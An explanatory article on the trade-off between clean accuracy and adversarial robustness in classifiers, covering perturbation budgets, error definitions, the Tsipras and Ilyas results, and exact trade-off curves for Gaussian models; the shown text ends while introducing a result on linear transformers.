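# The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in classical and quantum learning algorithms

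## What accuracy and robustness mean, and what would count as a trade-off

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Training adjusts its parameters so that it labels a collection of examples correctly, and researchers then test it on new examples from the same source. Its clean accuracy is the share of these new examples it labels correctly, where "clean" means that nobody has tampered with the inputs.

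In 2013 researchers found that image classifiers that are highly accurate on unaltered, or "clean", images can misclassify copies altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and a classifier is robust if it still classifies them correctly. Some training methods make classifiers more robust but usually less accurate on clean inputs. Since about 2018 researchers have disagreed over whether that loss of accuracy is avoidable.

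A quantum classifier encodes its input in a quantum state and derives a label from measurements. The same question arises for these classifiers, but the adversary disturbs a quantum state instead of a list of numbers.

### The adversary and the budget

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, called its features. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The adversary adds a perturbation, a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers. With no limit on the changes, the adversary could replace the picture with a different one, so researchers set a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in some stated distance.

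Two distances are common. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the adversary shifts every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, or about 0.03, the perturbation has an l-infinity size of 0.03 and an l2 size of about 1.74. If the adversary instead changes only one number, by 0.5, the result is a coloured speck, and both sizes are 0.5. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows the faint overall shift and forbids the speck, while an l2 budget of 0.5 does the opposite. These are the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 on the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the leaderboard's l-infinity budget is 4/255.

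Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features and checks its sign. The adversary moves each feature by ε in the direction that pushes the sum toward the wrong sign. If there are n features and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum shifts by εmn, which grows with n even though the perturbation's l-infinity size stays at ε. The same method works on neural networks, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. In one example, shifting each feature by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave to an ImageNet photograph.

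Random noise is far less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of the same size, because its effects on the classifier's output mostly cancel. Training on random noise also gives little protection against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random shifts of size ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, against 89.4% for a network without that training. Training on adversarial digits reduced this error rate to 17.9%. Robust accuracy should therefore be distinguished from accuracy under noise. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Accuracy under noise is the share it labels correctly after one fixed perturbation or noise process.

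Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and counts the images that the network still classifies correctly under all four. A better attack could only lower that count, so published figures for robust accuracy are upper bounds.

### The Bayes classifier and adversarial training

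The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label for each input, which gives it the highest possible clean accuracy on a given distribution of inputs and labels. If a blurred digit is a "3" in 90% of cases and a "5" in the rest, the Bayes classifier labels it "3" and is wrong 10% of the time. Nobody knows what the Bayes classifier is for photographs, but theorists use it as a fixed point of comparison. Its definition does not include an adversary, so it is not guaranteed to be robust.

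Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that is large when the model favours the wrong label. Adversarial training looks for parameters that do well on the worst perturbed version of each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

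where x is an input, y its label, δ the perturbation and E the average over the distribution. The inner maximum is the attack. In practice the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent: it starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats. The outer minimum is training, in which the program adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples just found. The extra work is considerable. With the ten attack steps that are usual on CIFAR-10, each training iteration costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

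The y in the formula is the label of the original input. This is harmless as long as no allowed perturbation changes the correct label.

### Three ways to count an error

Here, h is the classifier's answer, c is the correct label, x is the original input and x′ is the perturbed input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. Liu (2026) uses the same three in a chapter on classical and quantum classifiers.

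- The answer is wrong against the original label: h(x′) ≠ c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this the corrupted-instance definition.
- The answer has changed from the classifier's own earlier prediction, right or wrong: h(x′) ≠ h(x). This is the prediction-change definition. The probability that a perturbation does not change the prediction is the classifier's prediction stability.
- The answer is wrong against the label of the perturbed input: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). This is the error-region definition.

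A small example shows the difference between accuracy and robustness. The inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely. The correct label is "low" for 1, 2 and 3 and "high" for 4. The adversary may move an input to a neighbouring number or leave it unchanged. We can compare a classifier that is always correct with one that answers "low" to every input.

| Inputs counted as errors, out of 4 | Always correct | Always "low" |
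|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong against the original label | 2 | 1 |
| Changed from its own prediction | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong against the label of the perturbed input | 0 | 2 |

The disagreement comes from the moves from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 3. Both change the correct label (they are label-changing perturbations), so a good classifier should change its answer. The correct classifier does, and this counts as a failure under two of the three definitions. The other classifier still answers "low" when the adversary turns a 3 into a 4. That answer is wrong, but it counts as a failure only under the error-region definition.

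If no allowed perturbation changes the correct label, so that c(x′) = c(x), the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions always agree. The prediction-change definition also agrees with them if the classifier is right on every unperturbed input. Without those conditions, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of random bits with a rule that answers "yes" only if certain listed bits are all 1. If the true rule lists four bits and the learned rule lists a hundred, then by their formulas an adversary must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer (the prediction-change definition), but no more than five to reach a string that the learned rule gets wrong (the error-region definition).

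"Robust accuracy" normally refers to the corrupted-instance definition. Benchmarks use this definition because people have labelled the test images but not every perturbed version of them. Croce and colleagues rely on perturbation budgets chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

That assumption holds for most images at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, though not for all. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that had fooled their best model. By their criterion, 727 of these no longer passed as pictures of the labelled class, and for 39% of those, most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer as the network. If the people are credited with every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test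 set is 90.46%. The three people were members of the research team, so the figure is rough. Still, it suggests that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target on this benchmark, because reaching it would mean giving some images labels that people no longer think fit.

At larger budgets the assumption can fail badly. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a handwritten-digit classifier that was proven to keep the right label on 87% of test digits under any l-infinity perturbation of up to 0.4. They then altered digits within that budget so that people read them as different digits. The classifier often kept its original answer, as the classifier that always answers "low" would, and agreed with the people on 60% of the digits altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand.

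Some researchers conclude that the definition should change. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes that a classifier should keep its label constant around an input only as far as the Bayes classifier does. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes that the model's label probabilities at each perturbed input should match the true probabilities at that input. In the four-number example, the correct classifier makes no errors under either proposal. But both proposals refer to the Bayes classifier or the true probabilities, which the learner is trying to find.

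### Three claims that share a name

Making no change at all is always within the budget. An input that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation is therefore one it also gets right untouched, and its robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy. (Accuracy under noise has no such ceiling, because a fixed perturbation may happen to push a misclassified input over to the right side.)

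The gap between a single model's clean and robust accuracy measures what an adversary can do to that model, not a trade-off between the two. In 2021 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy, but the difference doesn't show whether the model gave up any clean accuracy to become robust. Finding that out requires comparing classifiers. In the four-number example, the correct classifier scores 100% clean and 50% robust, while the classifier that always answers "low" scores 75% on both. The second classifier has no gap, but it gives up 25 points of clean accuracy to gain 25 points of robust accuracy.

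The literature uses "trade-off" for at least three different claims about such comparisons.

(a) The trade-off lies in the distribution. No classifier, even one built with unlimited data, has both the best possible clean accuracy and the best possible robust accuracy. In the four-number example, for instance, only the correct classifier reaches 100% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is below 75%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a less artificial distribution has the same property.

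(b) The trade-off comes from a limited model class or limited data. A classifier that is best at both exists, but it is outside the model class, or there are too few examples to find it. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks where every simple classifier faces a trade-off but a more complex one does not. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that, with limited data, training on perturbed examples can raise the error on clean inputs even when every added label is correct and the ideal model is perfectly accurate and robust.

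(c) Present training methods lower clean accuracy. This claim is about existing models, and the evidence for it is strong. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

A trade-off that comes from the data distribution applies to every model class and training method. However, a loss measured in trained models doesn't establish such a trade-off, because the loss could come from the distribution, the model class or the training method. Bunzel's figures are compatible with the argument in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) that classifiers both robust and accurate exist for standard image datasets, but current methods fail to find them.

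Much of the dispute over claim (a) for real images is about human vision. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that if perturbations are imperceptible by definition, a person is already an accurate and robust classifier, so the data distribution cannot be the cause of the trade-off. Two years earlier, Tsipras and colleagues noted a problem with treating people as perfect classifiers: they can score below trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models exploit brittle features to which people are insensitive. Human vision would then show that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not whether it can have the best possible accuracy.

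Claim (a) is also strict, and a distribution can satisfy it by a negligible margin. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) show that for two-class problems where the classifier can take any shape, a robust classifier lies within a distance of order ε or √ε of the Bayes classifier, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. This geometric distance measures how far the decision regions have shifted. The resulting loss of clean accuracy depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary.

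## Features that predict the label but can be reversed by small changes

Tsipras and colleagues built a distribution in which the most accurate classifier is almost never robust. One feature is hard to reverse but sometimes predicts the wrong label. Each of the other features barely predicts the label on its own, but together they almost always predict it correctly. A small change to each of them reverses their combined prediction.

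### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y with probability 1 − p. Each of the other d features follows a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, while one that uses only the sign of one of the other features is right 51.2% of the time.

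Averaging the weak features works far better. The average has the same mean as each feature, ηy, but its standard deviation is 1/√d instead of 1. In the example, the mean is 0.03 on the correct side of zero and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations short of its mean, which happens for about one input in 740. The error rate is the same for any d if η = 3/√d, and lower if η is larger, so averaging exceeds 99% clean accuracy whenever η is at least 3/√d.

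An adversary with an l-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves each mean from ηy to −ηy without changing the variance. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The change is hard to notice in any single weak feature because each has a standard deviation of 1. x₁ is either +1 or −1, so an adversary with a budget below 1 can't change its sign. x₁ is therefore a robust feature, while the average of the weak features is a non-robust feature.

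### Why high clean accuracy forces low robust accuracy

The theorem covers every possible classifier on this distribution. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p) against an adversary with a budget of 2η or more. (Here δ is a share of errors, not a perturbation, and p is at least 0.5.)

For the proof it is enough to look at one attack, the one that subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature and leaves x₁ alone, because the worst attack does at least as much damage. In any input, x₁ points to one class and the weak features come from the distribution of one class. Two probabilities, each averaged over the two classes, describe how a classifier handles them:

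- A is the probability that it answers against both when x₁ and the weak features point to the same class.
- B is the probability that it sides with x₁ when they point to different classes.

On clean inputs the weak features always come from the true class. With probability p, x₁ points there too, and the classifier errs with probability A. With probability 1 − p, x₁ points to the wrong class, and the classifier errs if it sides with x₁. So

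clean error = pA + (1 − p)B.

Under the attack the weak features come from the wrong class. With probability p, x₁ is still right, and the classifier is correct if it sides with x₁. With probability 1 − p everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is correct only if it answers against both. So

accuracy under the attack = pB + (1 − p)A.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + [p²/(1 − p)]A. Since p is at least 0.5, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this expression is at least the accuracy under the attack. The clean error is at most δ, so the robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p), which completes the proof.

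The trade-off comes from B. Following x₁ more often raises robust accuracy at a rate of p and lowers clean accuracy at a rate of 1 − p. With p = 0.95, each point of clean accuracy given up adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it, so the bound is tight at δ = 1 − p. The bound is also nearly tight for clean accuracies between 95% and 100%. For example, a classifier that follows x₁ on a random 18% of inputs and the average on the rest has about 99% clean accuracy and 17% robust accuracy.

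More data does not remove the trade-off, because the proof does not depend on a training set. With unlimited examples, a learner would approach the Bayes classifier for this distribution, which weights x₁ and the weak features by how informative they are. In the example, that classifier has a clean accuracy of about 99.95% and a robust accuracy under 1%. When examples are few, however, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy.

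Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training gives a different linear classifier from standard training when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of ε = 2η. Minimising the loss on perturbed inputs gives every weak feature a weight of zero, and both accuracies equal p. This happens because a weight w on a weak feature moves the score toward the correct label by ηw on average, but the adversary can move it back by εw. When ε exceeds η, the net effect of the feature is to move the score toward the wrong label.

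Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed the same pattern. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. When ordinary training used only the few most strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding pixels raised its accuracy on unperturbed images but lowered its robustness.

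### The conditions behind the theorem

The strong feature x₁ has to be imperfect, because if p were 1, x₁ alone would give 100% clean and robust accuracy. A classifier can always use x₁ alone, so robustness requires losing at most 1 − p in clean accuracy. This limit is five percentage points when p = 0.95 and a tenth of a point when p = 0.999. The theorem implies a large loss of robust accuracy for the most accurate classifier, but a robust classifier may lose very little clean accuracy.

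The trade-off arises only when the budget is large compared with η. If the budget is 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features still lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The averaging classifier then has 97.7% robust accuracy, which is higher than the accuracy of using x₁ alone, so there is no reason to give up the weak features.

The classes also have to overlap, at least after the adversary has perturbed the inputs. In this distribution they overlap so much that the attack changes the most probable label. A typical input with label +1 has x₁ = +1 and weak features that average 0.03. After the attack, the weak features average −0.03. Among unperturbed inputs with those values, the label −1 is more than three million times as common as +1. The Bayes classifier's prediction therefore changes, which is correct under the error-region definition but an error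 under the corrupted-instance definition used in the theorem. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in real image sets do not overlap at the usual perturbation budgets.

Photographs would therefore show this kind of trade-off only if they contained useful features that a small perturbation can reverse, and if the remaining features were not enough to reach the best clean accuracy.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

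The evidence for useful non-robust features in photographs comes mainly from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)], its correlation with the label, is positive. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary applies the worst allowed perturbation to each input. In the example above, the correlation of x₁ falls from 0.90 before the attack to 0.84 after it, while that of the scaled average of the weak features falls from 0.95 to −0.95. Ordinary training takes account of only the correlation before the attack, which is higher for the non-robust average than for x₁.

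To test whether CIFAR-10 contains such features, they trained an ordinary network and used it to alter the training images. For each image, they chose a target class and used projected gradient descent, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to find a perturbation that made the network output that class. They then labeled the altered image with the target class. To a person, nearly every image in the new training set looks unchanged and has the wrong label. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs in nine classes, with an l2 budget of 3.

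| Training set | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target is the next class in a fixed order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. The lowest row is the most informative because each kind of image there consistently has the same wrong label. For instance, every picture of a cat is labeled "deer". A network that had learned what cats look like would call the cats in the test set deer and score close to zero. To score 43.7%, the network must have used information that the perturbations added.

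A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which relies less on non-robust features. The new network then scored 5.8% on the true labels. It assigned 65.5% of test images to the next class in the order, so it had learned the visible content. With random targets, the network in the same control scored 25.2% on the true labels.

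These results show that small perturbations can carry information that generalises to ordinary photographs, but they do not show that a classifier needs this information, because robust features might supply it too. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-feature distribution in which ordinary training produces an accurate but non-robust classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In the theorem's terms, they found the weak features but did not measure p.

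A companion experiment used training images rebuilt to keep only what an adversarially trained network had extracted from them. Each rebuilt image started as an unrelated image, which was adjusted until the network's last internal layer responded as it had to the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% clean accuracy, compared with 95.3% on the originals. But most of that loss seems to come from the rebuilding, since images rebuilt with an ordinary network gave only 87.7%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found the opposite order, with 84.5% for the adversarially trained network's images and 81.5% for the ordinary network's. The experiment therefore gives no reliable figure for how much non-robust features add to accuracy.

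### Later replications and challenges

Later experiments support the relabelling result itself. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed order. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of small medical images and obtained accuracies well above chance on all five. On tissue slides in nine classes, for example, accuracy was 59%, against 11% for guessing. They also trained networks adversarially on the original images, at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points, and it fell most on the tissue slides, from 88.6% to 76.1%. The theorem gives reason to expect such a loss, but, like the losses Bunzel measured, it could have other causes.

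Non-robust features also appear in infinitely wide neural networks, where researchers can write them down. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes work on the neural tangent kernel, a formula that gives such a network's output after training. The output is a sum of functions of the input, each counted as a feature. For several architectures and image sets, these functions fall into robust and non-robust groups. Some of the non-robust functions separate cars from aeroplanes very accurately, though they look like random patterns to a person.

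The main challenge to the view that non-robust features belong to the data, rather than to the way networks learn from labels, comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers rebuilt images to hold only the features of an ordinary classifier, then used them to train networks by four methods. Three of these use no labels; one trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on top of each network and compared its accuracy with that reached after training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods retained 31% of that accuracy with non-robust features and 79% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, which weakens the claim that they are as real as ears and tails. The finding matters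 less for the trade-off, which concerns classifiers that learn from labels and would lose whatever accuracy the shortcuts give them if made robust.

Not every adversarial example uses a non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, after Preetum Nakkiran had constructed perturbations from which a new network could learn nothing. To measure how common such cases are, Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and checked whether four others, identical except for their random starting weights, also responded to the attacked images. If the other networks barely respond, the attack has exploited a quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. If they respond as they would to a real image of another class, the attack has changed features that all the networks use. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10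 network produced less than a tenth of the response in the other networks that a real image of the other class would. At the standard limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did.

Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that perturbs the network's weights during training and that earlier work had found to give some robustness without a loss of clean accuracy. The method removed many of the bugs and raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at an average l-infinity size of 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. It seems that a network can lose its bugs with little loss of clean accuracy, and that any unavoidable loss comes from making the features more robust.

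A rival explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than its internal layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit this interference. If interference were the only cause, a network with more dimensions might become robust without giving up any useful feature. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) supports the mechanism with experiments on small models and image networks, but concludes only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts. On synthetic data with features designed to be robust or non-robust, adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones, which left the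 network with fewer features to store and therefore less interference.

Non-robust features can also cause errors on clean images, so a robust network's loss of accuracy is a net figure. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network alone classified 10.0% of them correctly, and the robust network alone 4.3%, which leaves a net loss of 5.7 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 4.3% to fine patterns that mislead the ordinary network. When they blurred these images, which removes such patterns, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But some recovery would be expected whatever the cause, because they had selected images that the ordinary network got wrong. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from this group while others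 took their place, which could equally happen if many of the images were near a decision boundary.

### Whether causal features remove the conflict

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose avoiding the trade-off by using causal models, which represent how the data were generated as well as which quantities are correlated. They argue that accuracy on the training distribution rewards every correlation, including ones that hold only there, whereas robustness requires predictions that stay reliable when conditions change. A feature that causes the outcome should remain predictive after such a change, while a shortcut may not. They therefore propose judging a classifier by its interventional accuracy, which is its accuracy after specified changes to the process that generates the data.

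To illustrate this, the researchers simulated hospital readmissions. In the simulation, laboratory results affect whether a patient returns, while artefacts of each hospital's record-keeping predict readmission without causing it. The researchers tested several methods on a hospital left out of training. A model that used the full causal graph to discard non-causal variables did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with only partial causal knowledge and training data from many hospitals did better on the unseen hospital.

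There is some evidence that features which fail under attack also tend to fail when conditions change. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% on the tissue slides, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary one, and did better on four of the five image sets. They had not trained the ordinary networks on degraded images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

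Binkyte and colleagues describe the proposal's practical limits. A wrong causal graph leads to the wrong features, and data alone often cannot identify the right one. Training on several environments helps only if they differ in the relevant way. If every hospital shares the same artefact, the artefact looks like a stable cause. The simulation is a single synthetic case, chosen to show the conflict clearly.

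Keeping only causal features does not guarantee adversarial robustness. Binkyte and colleagues define robustness as stable performance across environments, whereas adversarial robustness requires correct answers under the worst small perturbation of each input. A feature can satisfy one definition but not the other. If the weak features in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues are causes of the label and x₁ is a by-product of it, a method that keeps only causal features would keep the ones an adversary can reverse and discard the robust one. If instead x₁ is the cause and the weak features are by-products, the method keeps x₁ and has 95% clean accuracy, the same as adversarial training. It still loses five percentage points of accuracy on the original distribution, but interventional accuracy does not count that loss.

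## Exact trade-off curves in Gaussian and linear models

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues only bounds how robust an accurate classifier can be. When each class follows a Gaussian distribution, researchers can write down the most robust classifier and calculate how much clean accuracy it gives up. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) does this for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The features are independent with variance 1, and their mean vector is μ in one class and −μ in the other.

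If the two classes are equally common, the Bayes classifier computes a weighted sum of the features, with the means μ as weights, and predicts the class from its sign. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the sign unchanged. Its clean accuracy is Φ(‖μ‖), where ‖μ‖ is the l2 length of μ and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

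### Equally common classes and an l2 budget

An adversary with an l2 budget of ε can shift every input by ε straight toward the other class. The class centres then lie ‖μ‖ − ε from the midpoint instead of ‖μ‖. No classifier can correctly classify more than a fraction Φ(‖μ‖ − ε) of the shifted inputs, so this fraction is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

The Bayes classifier reaches this limit. When its weights are scaled to length 1, a perturbation within the budget can move the weighted sum by at most ε, so its robust accuracy is exactly Φ(‖μ‖ − ε). The same classifier therefore has the highest standard and robust accuracy, and there is no trade-off. An attack can still lower its accuracy, for example from 97.7% to 84.1% when ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 1. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the adversary can make the two classes identical, and no classifier beats random guessing.

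### Unequal classes

If class +1 makes up a share π of the inputs, the Bayes classifier compares the weighted sum with a threshold of q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π). The rarer class +1 is, the more evidence the classifier needs before it answers +1. Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best robust classifier keeps the same weights but raises the threshold to

q / (2(1 − ε/‖μ‖)).

The adversary has moved the classes closer together, so each input is weaker evidence about its class, and the class proportions matter more. When the classes are equally likely, q is 0 and the threshold doesn't move.

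In one of their examples, ‖μ‖ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Moving from the Bayes classifier to the best robust classifier doubles the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39. By their formulas, this lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3% and raises robust accuracy from 79.2% to 81.4%. Always answering −1 would score 80% on both, so the Bayes classifier does worse under attack than a classifier that ignores its input. The loss of clean accuracy is entirely in the rare class, where the Bayes classifier recognises 62% of unperturbed inputs and the best robust classifier only 35%.

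Intermediate thresholds trace out the whole trade-off curve, and no classifier can beat it, not even a deep network with unlimited data. The proof starts from the fact that an adversary with budget ε expands a classifier's error region by ε in every direction. Under a Gaussian distribution, among all regions with a given probability, those with a single flat boundary are known to gain the least probability from this expansion. So for any classifier, some classifier with a flat boundary is at least as good on both measures.

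With three classes, a trade-off can arise even when the classes are equally common. Dobriban and colleagues place the third class's mean midway between the other two, so the inputs assigned to that class form a band. If the band is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input in it across an edge, and the band contributes nothing to robust accuracy. The best robust classifier may then never predict the middle class. Take a single feature with variance 1, class means of −1, 0 and 1, equal proportions and ε = 0.3. The Bayes classifier has 58.9% clean accuracy and 43.9% robust accuracy. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has 56.1% clean accuracy and 50.5% robust accuracy. A small change in the class proportions can make the best thresholds jump from one kind of classifier to the other.

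### An l-infinity budget

For a classifier with weights w, two equally common classes and an l-infinity budget of ε,

clean accuracy = Φ(Σμᵢwᵢ / ‖w‖) and
robust accuracy = Φ((Σμᵢwᵢ − εΣ|wᵢ|) / ‖w‖).

Suppose that one feature has a mean of 2, a hundred others have a mean of 0.2, and the budget is 0.2. The Bayes classifier uses the means as weights, so Σμᵢwᵢ = 4 + 100 × 0.04 = 8, ‖w‖ = √8 ≈ 2.83, and the weights add up to 22. Clean accuracy is Φ(8/2.83) = Φ(2.83), or 99.8%. Robust accuracy is Φ((8 − 0.2 × 22)/2.83) = Φ(1.27), or 89.8%.

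Dobriban and colleagues show that the best linear classifier against this adversary has weights equal to the feature means, each moved toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. Here the strong feature has a weight of 1.8 and the other hundred have zero. This classifier has a clean accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%, and a robust accuracy of Φ(1.8), or 96.4%.

No non-linear classifier has higher robust accuracy than the one-feature classifier. The adversary can shift every feature by 0.2 toward the other class. The hundred weak features then have a mean of zero in both classes and carry no information, while the strong feature has a mean of 1.8 or −1.8. The best possible accuracy on these shifted inputs is Φ(1.8), which the one-feature classifier achieves.

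Moving the means by less than the full budget gives the intermediate classifiers, and no linear classifier improves on any of them in both accuracy and robustness.

| Amount subtracted from each mean | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes classifier) | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 94.4% |
| 0.2 (most robust) | 97.7% | 96.4% |

The first step lowers clean accuracy by about 0.1 points and raises robust accuracy by more than 4.5 points. The second lowers clean accuracy by almost 2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.

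There is no trade-off on the same data under an l2 budget. With a budget of 1, the Bayes classifier has 96.6% robust accuracy and the one-feature classifier has 84.1%, so dropping the weak features would lower both standard and robust accuracy.

### Features with unequal noise

The absence of a trade-off under an l2 budget also depends on every feature having the same variance. If the features are independent with variances λᵢ, and the classes are equally common, the Bayes classifier gives feature i the weight μᵢ/λᵢ. The best robust classifier gives it μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ is zero without an adversary and increases with the budget. If all the variances are equal, adding τ divides every weight by the same factor and the classifier stays the same. If they differ, the features with the lowest variances lose the largest share of their weight.

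For example, suppose that two features have means of 3 and 1 and variances of 4 and 0.25, and that the l2 budget is 1. Then τ = 1. The Bayes weights are 0.75 and 4, which give 99.4% clean accuracy and 80.8% robust accuracy. The robust weights are 0.6 and 0.8, which give 98.0% and 89.7%. The second feature is more reliable on clean inputs because it has less noise, but its class means are only 2 apart, so a perturbation of size 1 can move an input from one mean to the midpoint.

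Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that the same trade-off appears in a model that learns new tasks from examples. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can use labelled examples in its input to label a new item without any change to its parameters. Kumano studies a simplified transformer in which attention, the step that combines information from different parts of the input, is linear. Each task consists of two equally common Gaussian classes, and the tasks differ only by a random rotation. The adversary perturbs only the new item, within an l2 budget.

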